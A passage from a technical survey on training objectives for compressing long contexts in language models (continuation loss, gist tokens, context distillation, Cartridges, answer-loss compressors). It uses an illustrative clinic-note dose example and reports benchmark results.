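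| Change to the restored note | BLEU | Share of original names and numbers falls? | New name or number appears? | Question that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "15 mg" becomes "20 mg" | 0.92 | Yes | Yes | What is the new dose? |
| "not" disappears | 0.92 | No | No | Did side effects cause the cut? |
| The two doses change places | 0.88 | No | No | What is the new dose? |
| Parking "is free" becomes "costs nothing" | 0.90 | No | No | None |

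BLEU gives the harmless rewording a lower score than two of the serious errors. Counting entities catches the wrong dose, but it can't detect a missing "not" or a changed relation. Detecting those errors requires questions about the relation itself, such as the drift questions.

Evaluations also need to count both the source entities that appear in the restored text and the restored entities that have no match in the source. In *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), a language model restored articles that simple rules had shortened. One rule left only 13.5% of entities intact at half length, but the restored articles contained 76% of the original entities. Across the word-level rules, 13% to 17% of the entities in the restored articles had no match in the source. That share rose to between 24% and 88% when the rules kept only a tenth of the text.

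A correct answer may come from the reader model's own knowledge, so a question test needs either passages that contradict common knowledge or a comparison in which the model answers without the text. As another control, *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) freezes the compressor and trains a small new decoder from scratch to reconstruct the text, so a pretrained reader's knowledge can't contribute.

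A wrong answer can also have causes other than lost information. *LatentPress* (2026) lists six kinds of failure that appear in answers to questions about long documents as compression increases. It attributes only one of them, a well-formed answer with the wrong fact, to information missing from the memory. The other five are faults such as blank output, endless repetition and refusing to answer.

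Checking whether compressed text keeps the required evidence can predict very well whether a model will answer correctly. In a small test in *KEEP-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 94.0% of questions correctly from the original contexts, 96.0% from compressed contexts that passed such a check, and 11.5% from compressed contexts that failed it. The test included only cases for which a faithful compression existed, and the passing and failing versions could come from different compressors.

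All these tests require the original text or a known answer, and a deployed reader may have neither. *Detecting Overflow in Compressed Token Representations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries to predict from the xRAG vector and the question alone whether the vector holds too little to answer. Its classifier ranked a failing case above a sound one about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That may be good enough for deciding when to fetch the full passage, but the classifier would miss too many errors to be relied on for checking a dose.

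## Training memory tokens to predict the text that follows

A compressor trained on continuation loss has to produce output that helps a model predict what comes next, but it doesn't have to reproduce the text it compresses. ICAE combines this loss with a reconstruction loss, while some recurrent-memory methods use it alone. These methods read a long text in segments and pass a few vectors from one segment to the next. Any long document can serve as training data, because predicting the later segments tests whether the memory of the earlier ones was useful.

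### What passes from one segment to the next

In *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022) put a set of memory tokens at the start of each segment and another at the end. The model reads the previous segment's memory from the tokens at the start. The tokens at the end can attend to the whole segment, and their output vectors become the memory for the next segment. The memory stays the same size and each segment overwrites it, so a detail from the first segment remains available only if it survives every later rewrite.

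To train memory tokens, backpropagation through time computes how changing an earlier memory would have improved a later prediction. It carries the error signal, or gradient, back through the segments in between, and each extra segment takes more computer memory. Bulatov and colleagues carried the gradient back through zero to four earlier segments. Going further back greatly improved predictions, but training with more memory tokens sometimes became unstable or ran out of computer memory.

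Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts*, keep the vectors from every segment instead of overwriting them. Their AutoCompressor turns each segment of up to 2,048 tokens into 50 vectors and puts all the vectors so far in front of the next segment. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\big(x^i_t \mid x^i_{<t}, \sigma_{<i}\big)$$

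where $x^i_t$ is token $t$ of segment $i$, $\sigma_{<i}$ is the set of vectors from all earlier segments, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the document. The gradient stops after two compression steps. Chevalier and colleagues assume that a model can learn what to store from a segment just by predicting the next one, and stopping early did not worsen their predictions on long segments.

Activation Beacon, a method from 2024, stores the keys and values of its memory tokens and spreads these tokens evenly through the segment, so that each can cover a short snippet. According to *Sentence-Anchored Gist Compression for Long-Context LLMs* (Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov, 2025), the method originally needed backpropagation through time, but an attention mask can be used instead. The model then processes the whole training text in one pass, and the mask prevents each segment from attending to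 the ordinary tokens of earlier segments. An error anywhere in the text can therefore send a gradient to any earlier memory token.

### Which details lower the loss

Lowering continuation loss raises a lower bound on the memory's information about the following text, just as lowering reconstruction loss does for the original text. Information about the original text reduces continuation loss only if it helps predict what follows.

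For a single detail $d$, the gain from adding it to a memory $z$ is

$$V(d) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x'_t \mid x'_{<t}, z, d)}{p(x'_t \mid x'_{<t}, z)}\right]$$

Here $x'_t$ is token $t$ of the following text, and $T$ is the training horizon, the amount of following text whose prediction errors are backpropagated to the step that wrote the memory. The average is over possible continuations of the text, so a detail that few of them use has a small gain. The model also conditions on the following text before token $t$, so remembering a name helps most at its first mention in a new segment and much less after that.

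Suppose the clinic note ends one segment and the next has 500 tokens. With invented numbers, the gains might be:

| Detail | Chance that the next segment uses it | Bits saved if it does | Expected saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject is a patient's medicine | 100% | 25 (0.05 per token) | 25 |
| The name Okafor | 80% | 10 | 8 |
| The new dose is 15 mg | 10% | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| Side effects did not cause the cut | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
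| Parking is free on Sundays | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

The name is worth more than 20 times as much as the dose. If the text mentions the dose again only after the training horizon, storing it gains nothing. The ranking also depends on the kind of training text. In prescription records that nearly always repeat the current dose, the chance of repetition might be 90%, and the dose would be worth about 3 bits.

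Chevalier and colleagues' results suggest that earlier text helps a model only a little in predicting what follows. They measured a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, on the last 2,048 tokens of 8,192-token documents. Perplexity was 5.40 with none of the earlier text, 5.07 with an AutoCompressor's 150 vectors, and 4.76 with all 6,144 earlier tokens. The full earlier text therefore reduced surprisal by about 0.18 bits per token, or 370 bits over the last 2,048 tokens, and the vectors achieved half that reduction. At a perplexity of 5.40, the earlier text has a total surprisal of about 15,000 bits, all of which a perfect copy would remove under the reconstruction loss. A memory that predicted the following text as well as the full earlier text did would achieve only about 2.5% of that reduction.

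Distant text helped even less. In a test on books with a smaller model, compressed vectors for the nearest 14,336 tokens lowered perplexity from 11.86 to 11.21. Adding vectors for the 14,336 tokens before those lowered it only to 11.18. Either distant text seldom helps, or the AutoCompressor, whose training stopped gradients after two compression steps, had not learned to keep what would help.

Continuation loss can teach exact storage when the later text requires it, though ordinary prose rarely repeats an earlier passage word for word. Bulatov and colleagues trained their model to copy a sequence and computed the loss only on the copy. The model copied perfectly when the source and copy together had 360 tokens, split across up to nine segments. *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT*, a 2023 follow-up, found that the same kind of memory could keep facts for up to two million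 tokens in synthetic tasks. The training horizon therefore limits what a model learns to store more than how long it can store it.

### Reconstructing everything or only what attention reads

*Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (Rae, Potapenko and colleagues, 2019) gave an early direct comparison of compression losses. Its model keeps the internal states of recent tokens in full. Transformer-XL, an older design, discards these states when they get old, but the Compressive Transformer uses a small convolutional network to merge every two to four neighbouring states into one.

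Rae and colleagues trained this network in three ways. One was to use the model's ordinary prediction loss, with gradients carried back through time. The others were local losses that need no such gradients. If $M$ is the set of old states and $C$ the compressed set, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{states}} = \lVert M - g(C)\rVert, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} = \lVert A(h,M) - A(h,C)\rVert$$

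where $g$ is a learned decoder and $A(h,\cdot)$ is what attention returns when the current states $h$ look things up in a memory. The loss on the left penalizes any lost information. The loss on the right allows the network to discard whatever the current text does not look up.

The researchers compared these losses, and some rules that need no training, by how well the model predicted Wikipedia text character by character:

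| How the model compresses old states | Bits per character (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Convolution, prediction loss | 0.996 |
| Convolution, reconstructing the states | 0.984 |
| Averaging neighbouring states | 0.982 |
| Keeping the states that received most attention | 0.980 |
| Convolution, reconstructing attention | 0.973 |

Reconstructing what attention reads worked best, while reconstructing the states themselves did no better than simple averaging. The differences are small, though. The run with the prediction loss came last, but it also used half the usual batch size to make room for longer sequences, so its result is weak evidence against that loss.

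The attention loss also covers only the lookups from the current text. If none of them involves Mrs Okafor's dose, the network can drop the dose without increasing the loss, and the dose will be missing if a later passage depends on it.

The memory helped most with rare words. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity for words that occurred more than 10,000 times in the training data was 7.8 with Transformer-XL and 7.6 with the Compressive Transformer. For words that occurred fewer than 100 times, the figures were 1,123 and 937. Many of the rare words are presumably names and technical terms that an article repeats, and continuation loss should favour keeping such details.

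### Good predictions and poor recall

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, tested how well such memories replace the full text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 3 billion more tokens, which the model read in segments of about 2,000. They call the memory tokens gist tokens, a name from Mu and colleagues' work on compressing instructions. The best of their three designs, like Activation Beacon, spreads gist tokens through each segment and stores their keys and values. At 4× compression, its perplexity on a set of mathematical texts was only about 0.1 higher than with full attention.

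Its scores on long-context tasks were much less even:

| Task | Full attention | 4× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 55.4 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.4 |
| Learning a task from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 10.0 |
| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 13.8 |

At 4× compression, the model lost about one point on each kind of question answering but more than half its score on synthetic recall, which requires repeating exact details. A design that passes on output vectors, as the Recurrent Memory Transformer and AutoCompressors do, scored 11.2 on recall at 4× but still scored 49.3 on questions with retrieved passages at 32×. Part of that second score may come from what Llama already knew, so the small losses on question answering are weaker evidence of a good memory than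 they appear.

Deng and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to restore the text from the gist tokens. Even a full-sized Llama model recovered only 77.3% of tokens at 4× compression and 10.0% at 32×. They also identified three situations in which the memory fails.

Predictions are worst just after a segment boundary, where the model has almost no uncompressed text to rely on. Perplexity falls as the segment goes on. Performance was also much worse when an answer had to start at a boundary than when it started in the middle of a segment.

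The model also tends to lose surprising details. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mr. Tree's special number is" followed by eight digits into documents about somebody else. At 8× compression, the model recalled the number 59.0% of the time, compared with 69.2% when the sentence was about the documents' own subject. When the detail was a food instead of a number, recall was 35.8% and 50.7%, respectively. At 4×, the subject made almost no difference, so questions about Mr. Tree are not harder in themselves. The gap at 8× probably comes from what the model stores when space is short. That fits the continuation loss, because a document about somebody else will rarely mention Mr. Tree again. A surprisal pruner, by contrast, would tend to keep the unexpected sentence.

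In the third case, the model starts to recall a long string correctly but makes a mistake partway through. Deng and colleagues asked models to recall 32-digit identifiers. With full attention, accuracy hardly depended on how many digits they checked. With gist tokens, accuracy on all 32 digits was less than half the accuracy on the first four. The string is spread over several gist tokens, and one bad token is enough to make the answer wrong.

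### Two changes to the objective

Deng and colleagues tried to improve recall by changing the loss in two ways. One change adds a reconstruction loss, for which a single-layer decoder must restore the snippet before each gist token from that token's keys and values. The decoder is deliberately weak so that it can't make up for a poor memory by guessing well. This loss rewards storing Mr. Tree's number even if the document never mentions it again.

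The other change keeps the continuation loss but gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. An ordinary language model computes the probability of each token twice, once with the full context and once with only the current segment. The weight is then

$$w_i \propto \exp\left[\min\left(\log\frac{p(x_i \mid \text{full context})}{p(x_i \mid \text{current segment})},\ \gamma\right)\right]$$

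where $\gamma$ is a cap. (The paper prints the fraction the other way up, but its text describes this version.) Suppose a later segment mentions Mrs Okafor's dose, and the earlier note raises the probability of "15" from 0.1 to 0.9. If the cap allows it, that token then counts nine times as much as a token that the note doesn't help to predict. But reweighting can protect only details that the training text uses again within the horizon, and it does nothing for a dose that never comes up.

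At 4× compression, adding reconstruction raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.0, reweighting raised it to 54.3, and both together raised it to 62.1. Scores on the two kinds of question answering barely changed, and the score for learning from many examples rose from 70.6 to 75.0 with both changes. Reconstruction did not harm the other tasks here, whereas it had lowered SAC's question-answering scores. At 16×, neither change improved recall much, and both together raised it only from 13.8 to 14.9.

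*TransformerFAM* (2024), which describes another model that carries a memory between blocks of text, reports that adding a reconstruction loss did not improve performance. This may not conflict with Deng and colleagues' result, because their decoder had to predict the original words, while the *TransformerFAM* loss compared the model's numerical outputs before and after compression.

### More vectors and more training

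Tarasov, Goncharova and Kuznetsov got good recall from continuation loss alone by compressing one sentence at a time. They put between one and eight gist tokens after every sentence. Ordinary tokens can attend only to their own sentence and to the gist tokens of earlier ones. The researchers trained four versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 4 billion tokens each and tested them on 100 examples per task:

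| Gist tokens per sentence | Recall | Questions about long documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 30.0 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 90.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 95.0 | 34.5 |
| Uncompressed model | 100.0 | 37.3 |

With one gist token per sentence, the model answered questions about long documents almost as well as the uncompressed model, but it could recall almost nothing exactly. With four gist tokens per sentence (about 6× compression), recall reached 90. Continuation loss therefore doesn't always lead to poor recall.

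The short segments may explain part of this success. Most of what a model needs from earlier text is close by, and when a segment is only one sentence long, even the previous sentence has to pass through the memory. Bulatov and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their model with ten memory tokens had lower surprisal than a model with no memory, by 0.26 bits per word with 150-word segments and by 0.57 bits with 50-word segments. Shorter segments thus increase the gain from storing details, even though the loss formula stays the same.

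The sentence rule also makes the memory depend on punctuation. In one test, the prompt listed questions, each followed by a numerical label with no full stop, so the model compressed each label together with the next question. Adding the full stops nearly doubled the score.

The architecture also matters. In *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025) found that gist tokens did consistently worse on long contexts than average pooling, which replaces a group of token states with their mean. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) use average pooling in their Latent Context Language Models. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters reads 1,024 tokens at a time and turns every 4, 8 or 16 of them into one vector for a 4-billion-parameter reader. The researchers trained the system for each ratio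 on nearly 400 billion tokens, about 100 times as many as Tarasov and colleagues used.

In most of the training, the reader predicts uncompressed passages that alternate with compressed ones, but about 17% of the pretraining data trains it to reproduce a compressed text. Li and colleagues added this reconstruction task because early models trained only on prediction lost exact strings. Early models trained only on reconstruction could copy text but do nothing else. Li and colleagues give no scores for these early models. They suspect that enough prediction training might recover exact details by itself, but didn't test that at scale.

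The final models had these scores on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks, and on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about clinical documents:

| Test | Full text | 4× | 8× | 16× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 94.5 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 77.0 |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 93.5 | 90.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
| Hardest RULER retrieval task, 16,000 tokens | 99.8 | 95.2 | 83.6 | 34.4 |
| LongHealth | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |

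At 4×, more training, a different architecture and some reconstruction together almost eliminated the recall failures. At 16×, they did not, and recall worsened as the text got longer. Replacing the reader with a larger, 8-billion-parameter model reduced the pretraining loss substantially, but again this did not improve recall. In an earlier version of the 16× system, the RULER score at 4,000 tokens fell from 75.1 to 71.2 with the larger reader. Li and colleagues suspect that their training data suited the smaller reader better.

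Letting the reader request the original text recovered most of the lost detail. The text is compressed in numbered segments of 1,024 tokens, and a tool returns the original text of any segment. On RULER's eight retrieval tasks, at 16× compression and 16,000 tokens, this raised the average score from 69.6 to 95.1. But a text of that length has only about 16 segments, and the reader could make up to 32 requests, so the test doesn't establish whether the reader used the compressed text to choose segments or simply read most of the original.

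## Matching the behaviour of the model that saw the full text

Context distillation trains a model that lacks some text to respond like a model that has it. The model with the text is the teacher and the one without it is the student. They are often the same network with different inputs. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) credits the method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. In compression, the student receives the compressed context $z$ in place of the original $x$, and training minimizes the distillation loss, added up over the tokens of a response:

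$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q,\,y} \sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q, y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid z, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

The average is over training prompts $q$ and responses $y$, which either the teacher or the student can write. If the teacher writes them, the student is not trained to continue after its own mistakes.

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so its direction matters whenever $z$ is too small for a perfect match. Suppose someone asks what dose Mrs Okafor will be on in June. The clinic note doesn't say, so the teacher divides its probability between 15 mg and 40 mg. Here are two imperfect students, with invented probabilities:

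| | 15 mg | 40 mg | 20 mg | Forward KL (bits) | Reverse KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Overconfident student | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 1.87 | 0.86 |
| Student that invents a dose | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 1.27 |

Forward KL, the direction in the formula above, weights each log ratio by the teacher's probability. It penalizes a student heavily for ruling out an answer to which the teacher gives high probability, but hardly at all for adding one to which the teacher gives almost none. Reverse KL swaps the two distributions and penalizes such additions more. Most of the compressors in this section use forward KL, so their training does little to discourage an occasional made-up answer.

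### The prompts are part of the objective

Distillation compares responses and never checks the compressed context itself. Write $x \setminus d$ for the text with a detail $d$ removed. The value of keeping $d$ is then roughly

$$V(d) = \mathbb{E}_q\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x \setminus d, q)\big)$$

If removing $d$ doesn't change the teacher's response to any training prompt, $V(d)$ is zero and the loss doesn't reward the compressor for storing it. The choice of training prompts is therefore part of the objective.

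Take two small sets of prompts about the clinic note, one about the dose and one about the cause of the cut. If the teacher is practically certain of every answer, the divergence caused by losing a detail is just the surprisal of the right answer without it. With invented figures, in bits:

| Prompt | Without "15" | Without "not" | Without the tablet shortage | Without the parking line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
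| Dose: What is her current dose? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dose: By how much did the dose fall? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cause: Did side effects cause the cut? | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cause: Why did the clinic cut the dose? | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

A compressor trained on the dose prompts has to keep the 15, but its memory can wrongly give side effects as the cause without increasing the loss. One trained on the cause prompts has to keep the "not" and the shortage but can lose the new dose. Neither is trained to keep the parking line. A zero in the table means that dropping the detail wouldn't increase the loss, though the compressor may still keep it.

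Distillation lets a designer write a prompt for any detail worth keeping, whereas continuation loss encourages keeping a detail only if the following text happens to use it. If the prompt is "Repeat the note word for word," the teacher, which has seen the full text, gives nearly all its probability to the exact text, so the distillation loss becomes almost the same as reconstruction loss. The repetition task in Latent Context Compilation has much the same effect.

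### Gist tokens

Early context distillation fine-tuned a separate model for every prompt. Mu and colleagues wanted one model that could compress any instruction without further training. In their setting, $x$ is an instruction such as "Translate this to French" and $q$ is the text to translate. Their objective, which they call meta-distillation, averages over instructions as well as inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,q}\Big[D\big(p(y \mid x, q)\,\|\,p_G(y \mid G(x), q)\big)\Big]$$

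$G(x)$ is the set of keys and values that the language model computes at the gist tokens, and $p_G$ is the same model reading them.

For training, Mu and colleagues add a gist token to the vocabulary and put one or more copies between the instruction and the input. They change the attention mask so that the gist tokens can attend to the instruction but later tokens cannot. Information about the instruction can therefore reach the response only through the gist tokens. The mask change takes about ten lines of code, and the rest is ordinary instruction tuning.

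The training data were about 130,000 examples with responses written by versions of GPT-3. Fine-tuning on these sampled responses has the same minimum as the KL objective, because the two losses differ only by the teacher's entropy. However, a single sampled response gives much less information about the teacher's probabilities than the full distribution does.

Three other models served for comparison. The positive control had the same training and a gist token but no mask, so it could read the whole instruction. The negative control never saw the instruction. A third model saw only the start of the instruction's most distinctive word, such as "salary" for a request to write a letter asking for a raise. ChatGPT then compared each model's responses with those of the positive control, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the win rates were:

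| What the model could read | Instructions from training, new inputs (%) | New instructions (%) | New instructions written by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gist token | 48.6 | 49.7 | 45.8 |
| One keyword | 34.5 | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| No instruction | 31.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |

The human-written instructions averaged about 26 tokens, which is the source of the paper's 26× compression figure. On 100 of these instructions, human judges gave the gist model a win rate of 52.3%. FLAN-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model with a separate encoder, did somewhat worse, with win rates of 46.2% on new instructions and 42.5% on human-written ones.

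A model given compressed text can respond as well as one that saw the full text without giving the same responses. The LLaMA and FLAN-T5 gist models exactly matched the responses of their positive controls, which saw the full instructions, nearly half the time on instructions from training, but only about 10% of the time on human-written ones.

These results are limited evidence about how well gist tokens compress documents. The instructions in the training data averaged only about 20 tokens, and most select a task the model can already do. Selecting a task takes little information, whereas one gist token in LLaMA-7B holds 262,144 numbers across its layers. Using up to ten gist tokens hardly changed the results and sometimes made them worse. A model can't recover a page of doses and dates by recognizing a familiar task, and Deng and colleagues' gist-token models recalled exact details poorly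 even at 4× compression.

The failures that Mu and colleagues describe also involve literal details. One instruction listed the categories a news headline could have, including "Arts & Culture", but the FLAN-T5 gist model answered "Culture".

Shopify, an e-commerce company, uses distilled gist tokens to compress a much longer text, the system prompt of an agent in its assistant Sidekick, from about 6,000 tokens to about 1,500. It trains only the embeddings of the gist tokens, rather than a general compressor, to reduce the KL divergence between the model's outputs with the full prompt and with the gist tokens. Each embedding starts as the average of the embeddings of the four prompt tokens it replaces, which made the initial loss seven times lower.

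At 350 requests per minute, the median time for a complete response fell from 6.8 to 4.2 seconds, and Shopify needed 14% fewer GPUs for this traffic. Shopify reports no loss of prediction quality but gives no accuracy figures. Quality began to fall beyond 4× compression, far below the 26× for short instructions. Averaging the loss per response token made the model hallucinate, and Shopify avoided this by averaging over the batch, which gives long responses more weight.

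### Caches trained on conversations

A Cartridge is a small KV cache that Eyuboglu and colleagues train to stand in for one long document or collection. Such a document comes with no training prompts, so the model generates them from chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens, in a process called self-study. One copy of the model receives a chunk and a generic instruction to start a conversation, for example by asking a question or requesting a summary. A second copy, which also receives the chunk, writes the reply.

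The teacher is the model with the chunk in context, and the student is the same frozen model with the cache. Training minimizes the forward KL divergence between them by updating only the cache's keys and values. A good cache for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 30 minutes to train on eight H100 chips, so the method makes sense only for documents that people query many times.

Training a cache by self-study, rather than to predict the document's own words, changes both the training text and the loss. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested each change separately. To test the loss, they trained caches on identical synthetic conversations with either next-token prediction or distillation. On MTOB, a test of translating the rare language Kalamang with the help of a grammar book, next-token prediction scored 24.9 on chrF, which measures overlap of character sequences, and distillation scored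 33.5. On the clinical questions of LongHealth, distillation raised accuracy from 47.6% to 51.3%.

In the other test, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept distillation and varied the conversations. Using five types of opening instruction instead of one raised the MTOB score from 24.1 to 32.0, about as much as changing the loss had. It also added about five points on LongHealth but made no difference on QASPER, a set of mostly factual questions about research papers. They note that longer training with next-token prediction might close the gap with distillation, so distillation's advantage may be that it needs less training.

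A comparison from outside long-document reading also favours distillation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compress*, turn a passage into eight memory tokens and average them into a single embedding for search, clustering and similar tasks. They trained the same Llama 2 encoder on 32,000 Wikipedia samples with three losses:

| Loss | Average score on 14 tasks | Standard deviation over five runs |
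|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 35.79 | 2.65 |
| Continuation | 46.22 | 5.32 |
| Continuation with distillation | 52.49 | 1.37 |

Reconstruction scored lower than a weighted average of the untrained model's outputs, which scored 40.46. Much of distillation's lead over plain continuation may come from being more consistent across runs, because continuation runs ranged from 42.95 to 51.85. Continuation training also produced embeddings that varied along only about 10 effective dimensions, compared with about 100 for distillation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that matching the teacher's whole distribution preserves more information about rare tokens.

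The printed formula doesn't quite support this explanation. It gives the log ratio only for the token that came next, which has the same gradient as ordinary continuation loss. Presumably the training code averages this log ratio over the whole vocabulary. Scores on the tasks also depend mostly on placing texts with similar meanings close together, so a high score doesn't show that an embedding contains a detail such as a particular dose.

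### What the conversations leave out

*Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) measured what happens to facts that self-study rarely mentions. For nine caches trained on company earnings reports, it counted how many training samples contained each number in the source. The generated questions favoured prose over tables. For a Lockheed Martin report, 87% of the samples included a $264 million fall in operating profit, while only 3% to 5% included the net sales figures from the table. All four test questions that needed those sales figures got wrong answers.

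Across 28 test questions, 87% of those answered correctly relied on numbers that each appeared in at least a quarter of the samples. But 46% of those answered wrongly did too, so frequent mention isn't enough to ensure a correct answer. One cache had to supply the return on a Dow Jones transport index but gave the S&P 500's return instead, though both numbers had appeared in 69% of the samples. The cache had kept the values but not which index each belonged to, the same kind of error as swapping Mrs Okafor's old and new doses.

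Hardalov and colleagues changed the procedure so that a larger model writes 20 varied questions at a time, with more questions for longer documents. Coverage improved, but dense tables remained hard to compress. On the earnings reports, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.8 with the full relevant report, 62.7 with a cache compressed 2×, 50.7 at 10× and 23.0 at 100×. On technical support documents, it scored about 75 at every ratio, the same as with the full text.

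Self-study prompts are also always about the document, so training does not constrain the model's behaviour on other topics. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that caches trained this way disrupted answers to unrelated questions more than the full document did. When asked for a short biography of "John Doe", a model with a cache of patient records wrote that he had pancreatic cancer. When asked when the Dalai Lama was born, it invented a quotation from the records and gave the wrong year.

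Another test used questions that a different document from the same field would have answered. Models with the full text, with no text, or with a cache from which a rule had deleted entries declined to answer 36% to 98% of the time. Models with Cartridges declined at most 10% of the time. Someone who loads the wrong patient's cache may therefore get a confident answer about a dose that the cache doesn't contain.

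Laguna and colleagues reduced the damage by using general requests for a small share of the training, with the model given no document as the teacher. Even a 1% share helped substantially, and a 5% share did so with little or no loss of accuracy on the document itself. Telling the model to ignore an irrelevant document didn't reliably work.

Other documents in memory cause a similar problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that pairs of separately trained caches worked together, but when Hardalov and colleagues loaded 20 at once, one per patient, accuracy on LongHealth fell to 26.0%, from 73.6% with only the relevant cache. Guessing would give 20%. When a quarter of the training examples included other patients' caches, accuracy with all 20 loaded was 77.8%.

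### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Even with ideal prompts, a student that matches its teacher perfectly also reproduces the teacher's errors. Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed*, show a case in which the retrieved documents contain the right answer, but the full-text model gets it wrong and the distilled compressor learns the same wrong answer. They also find that a substantial share of the distilled model's errors matches the teacher's.

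Their remedy is to distil only on questions that the teacher answers correctly, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on the rest. At 16× compression, the resulting system beat the full-text Mistral 7B by more than two points on average across five sets of questions. The full-text model had no training on those questions, which may account for some of the difference. The remedy requires known answers, which nobody has for most private documents.

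The direction of the KL divergence affects how quickly errors pass to the student. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, studied distillation from larger models to smaller ones, without compression. They trained teachers to end a list one item early about a fifth of the time, a mistake the students almost never made before distillation. Within 42 training steps, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05.

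The reverse-KL update for a token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it, so a student is slow to learn anything it would almost never write. With five times as many steps, three of eight runs with a Qwen student still learned the error. The same scaling should also slow the learning of correct but surprising details, so reverse KL is not an easy fix for a compressor. For example, a student that gives Mrs Okafor's new dose a probability of 0.001 would get only a small update towards it.

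Details that the teacher (the model that saw the full text) overlooks are harder to detect than its wrong answers. Suppose the text says that side effects were not the cause, but the teacher misses the "not" and blames them. A compressor that deletes the word then has no loss, while one that keeps it, and so leads the reader to the right answer, is penalised. Long inputs make such oversights more likely, and self-study partly avoids them by giving the teacher only a short chunk.

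But the teacher then has only that chunk as context. Suppose that in a later chunk, the clinic puts Mrs Okafor back on 40 mg. If the question is her current dose, the teacher outputs 15 mg when given the earlier chunk and 40 mg when given the later one, and training pushes the cache towards both answers.

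## Keeping what raises the likelihood of the right answer

Training on answer loss replaces the teacher's output with a known correct answer, so reproducing the teacher's mistakes doesn't lower a compressor's loss. A compressed context can even score better on this loss than the full context. Suppose the teacher, a reader with the whole clinic note, gives Mrs Okafor's current dose, 15 mg, a probability of 0.9 and the old dose, 40 mg, a probability of 0.1. Given only "Mrs Okafor's dose is now 15 mg", the reader might give 0.99 and 0.01. The answer loss falls from 0.15 bits to 0.01. The distillation loss, which is zero when the output matches the teacher's exactly, rises to 0.21 bits because the reader no longer gives 40 mg the teacher's probability of 0.1.

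The drawback is that somebody has to supply questions with known answers, so most of this work uses public question sets and systems that retrieve documents from a large collection such as Wikipedia.

### Scoring sentences and summaries by their usefulness

*RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) trains two query-aware compressors that turn retrieved passages into shorter, ordinary text. One selects sentences and the other writes a summary, while the language model that takes their output as input stays frozen.

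To train the sentence selector, they take the 20 top-ranked sentences from five retrieved passages and put each one in front of the question separately. The reader then scores the sentence by the log probability it gives the target output, or, for question answering, by whether it produces the correct answer. The best sentence becomes the positive example $s^+$. Up to five sentences that did clearly worse become negative examples $s^-$, with preference for those that most resemble the question. A small encoder with 110 million parameters learns to tell them apart by minimizing

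$$-\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,s^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,s^+)} + \sum_{s^-} e^{\text{sim}(q,s^-)}}$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the inner product of two embeddings. Because the negatives look relevant, the encoder has to learn the difference between being on topic and being useful. LongLLMLingua, by contrast, scores text by how well it predicts the question, and can give the number 15 a low score for that reason.

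The summarizer, a model with 775 million parameters, learns from summaries that GPT-3.5 writes given the passages and the question. The training target for each example is the summary that best helps the reader model predict the right answer, or an empty string if the reader model predicts it better with no added text. Between 4% and 24% of the training examples have an empty target, depending on the dataset.

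These were the percentages of answers that exactly matched a reference, with the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2 as the reader. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google.

| Text given to the reader | Tokens | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.0 | 49.3 | 17.8 |
| Five passages | 660–684 | 39.4 | 62.4 | 32.8 |
| RECOMP, selected sentences | 37–75 | 36.6 | 59.0 | 30.4 |
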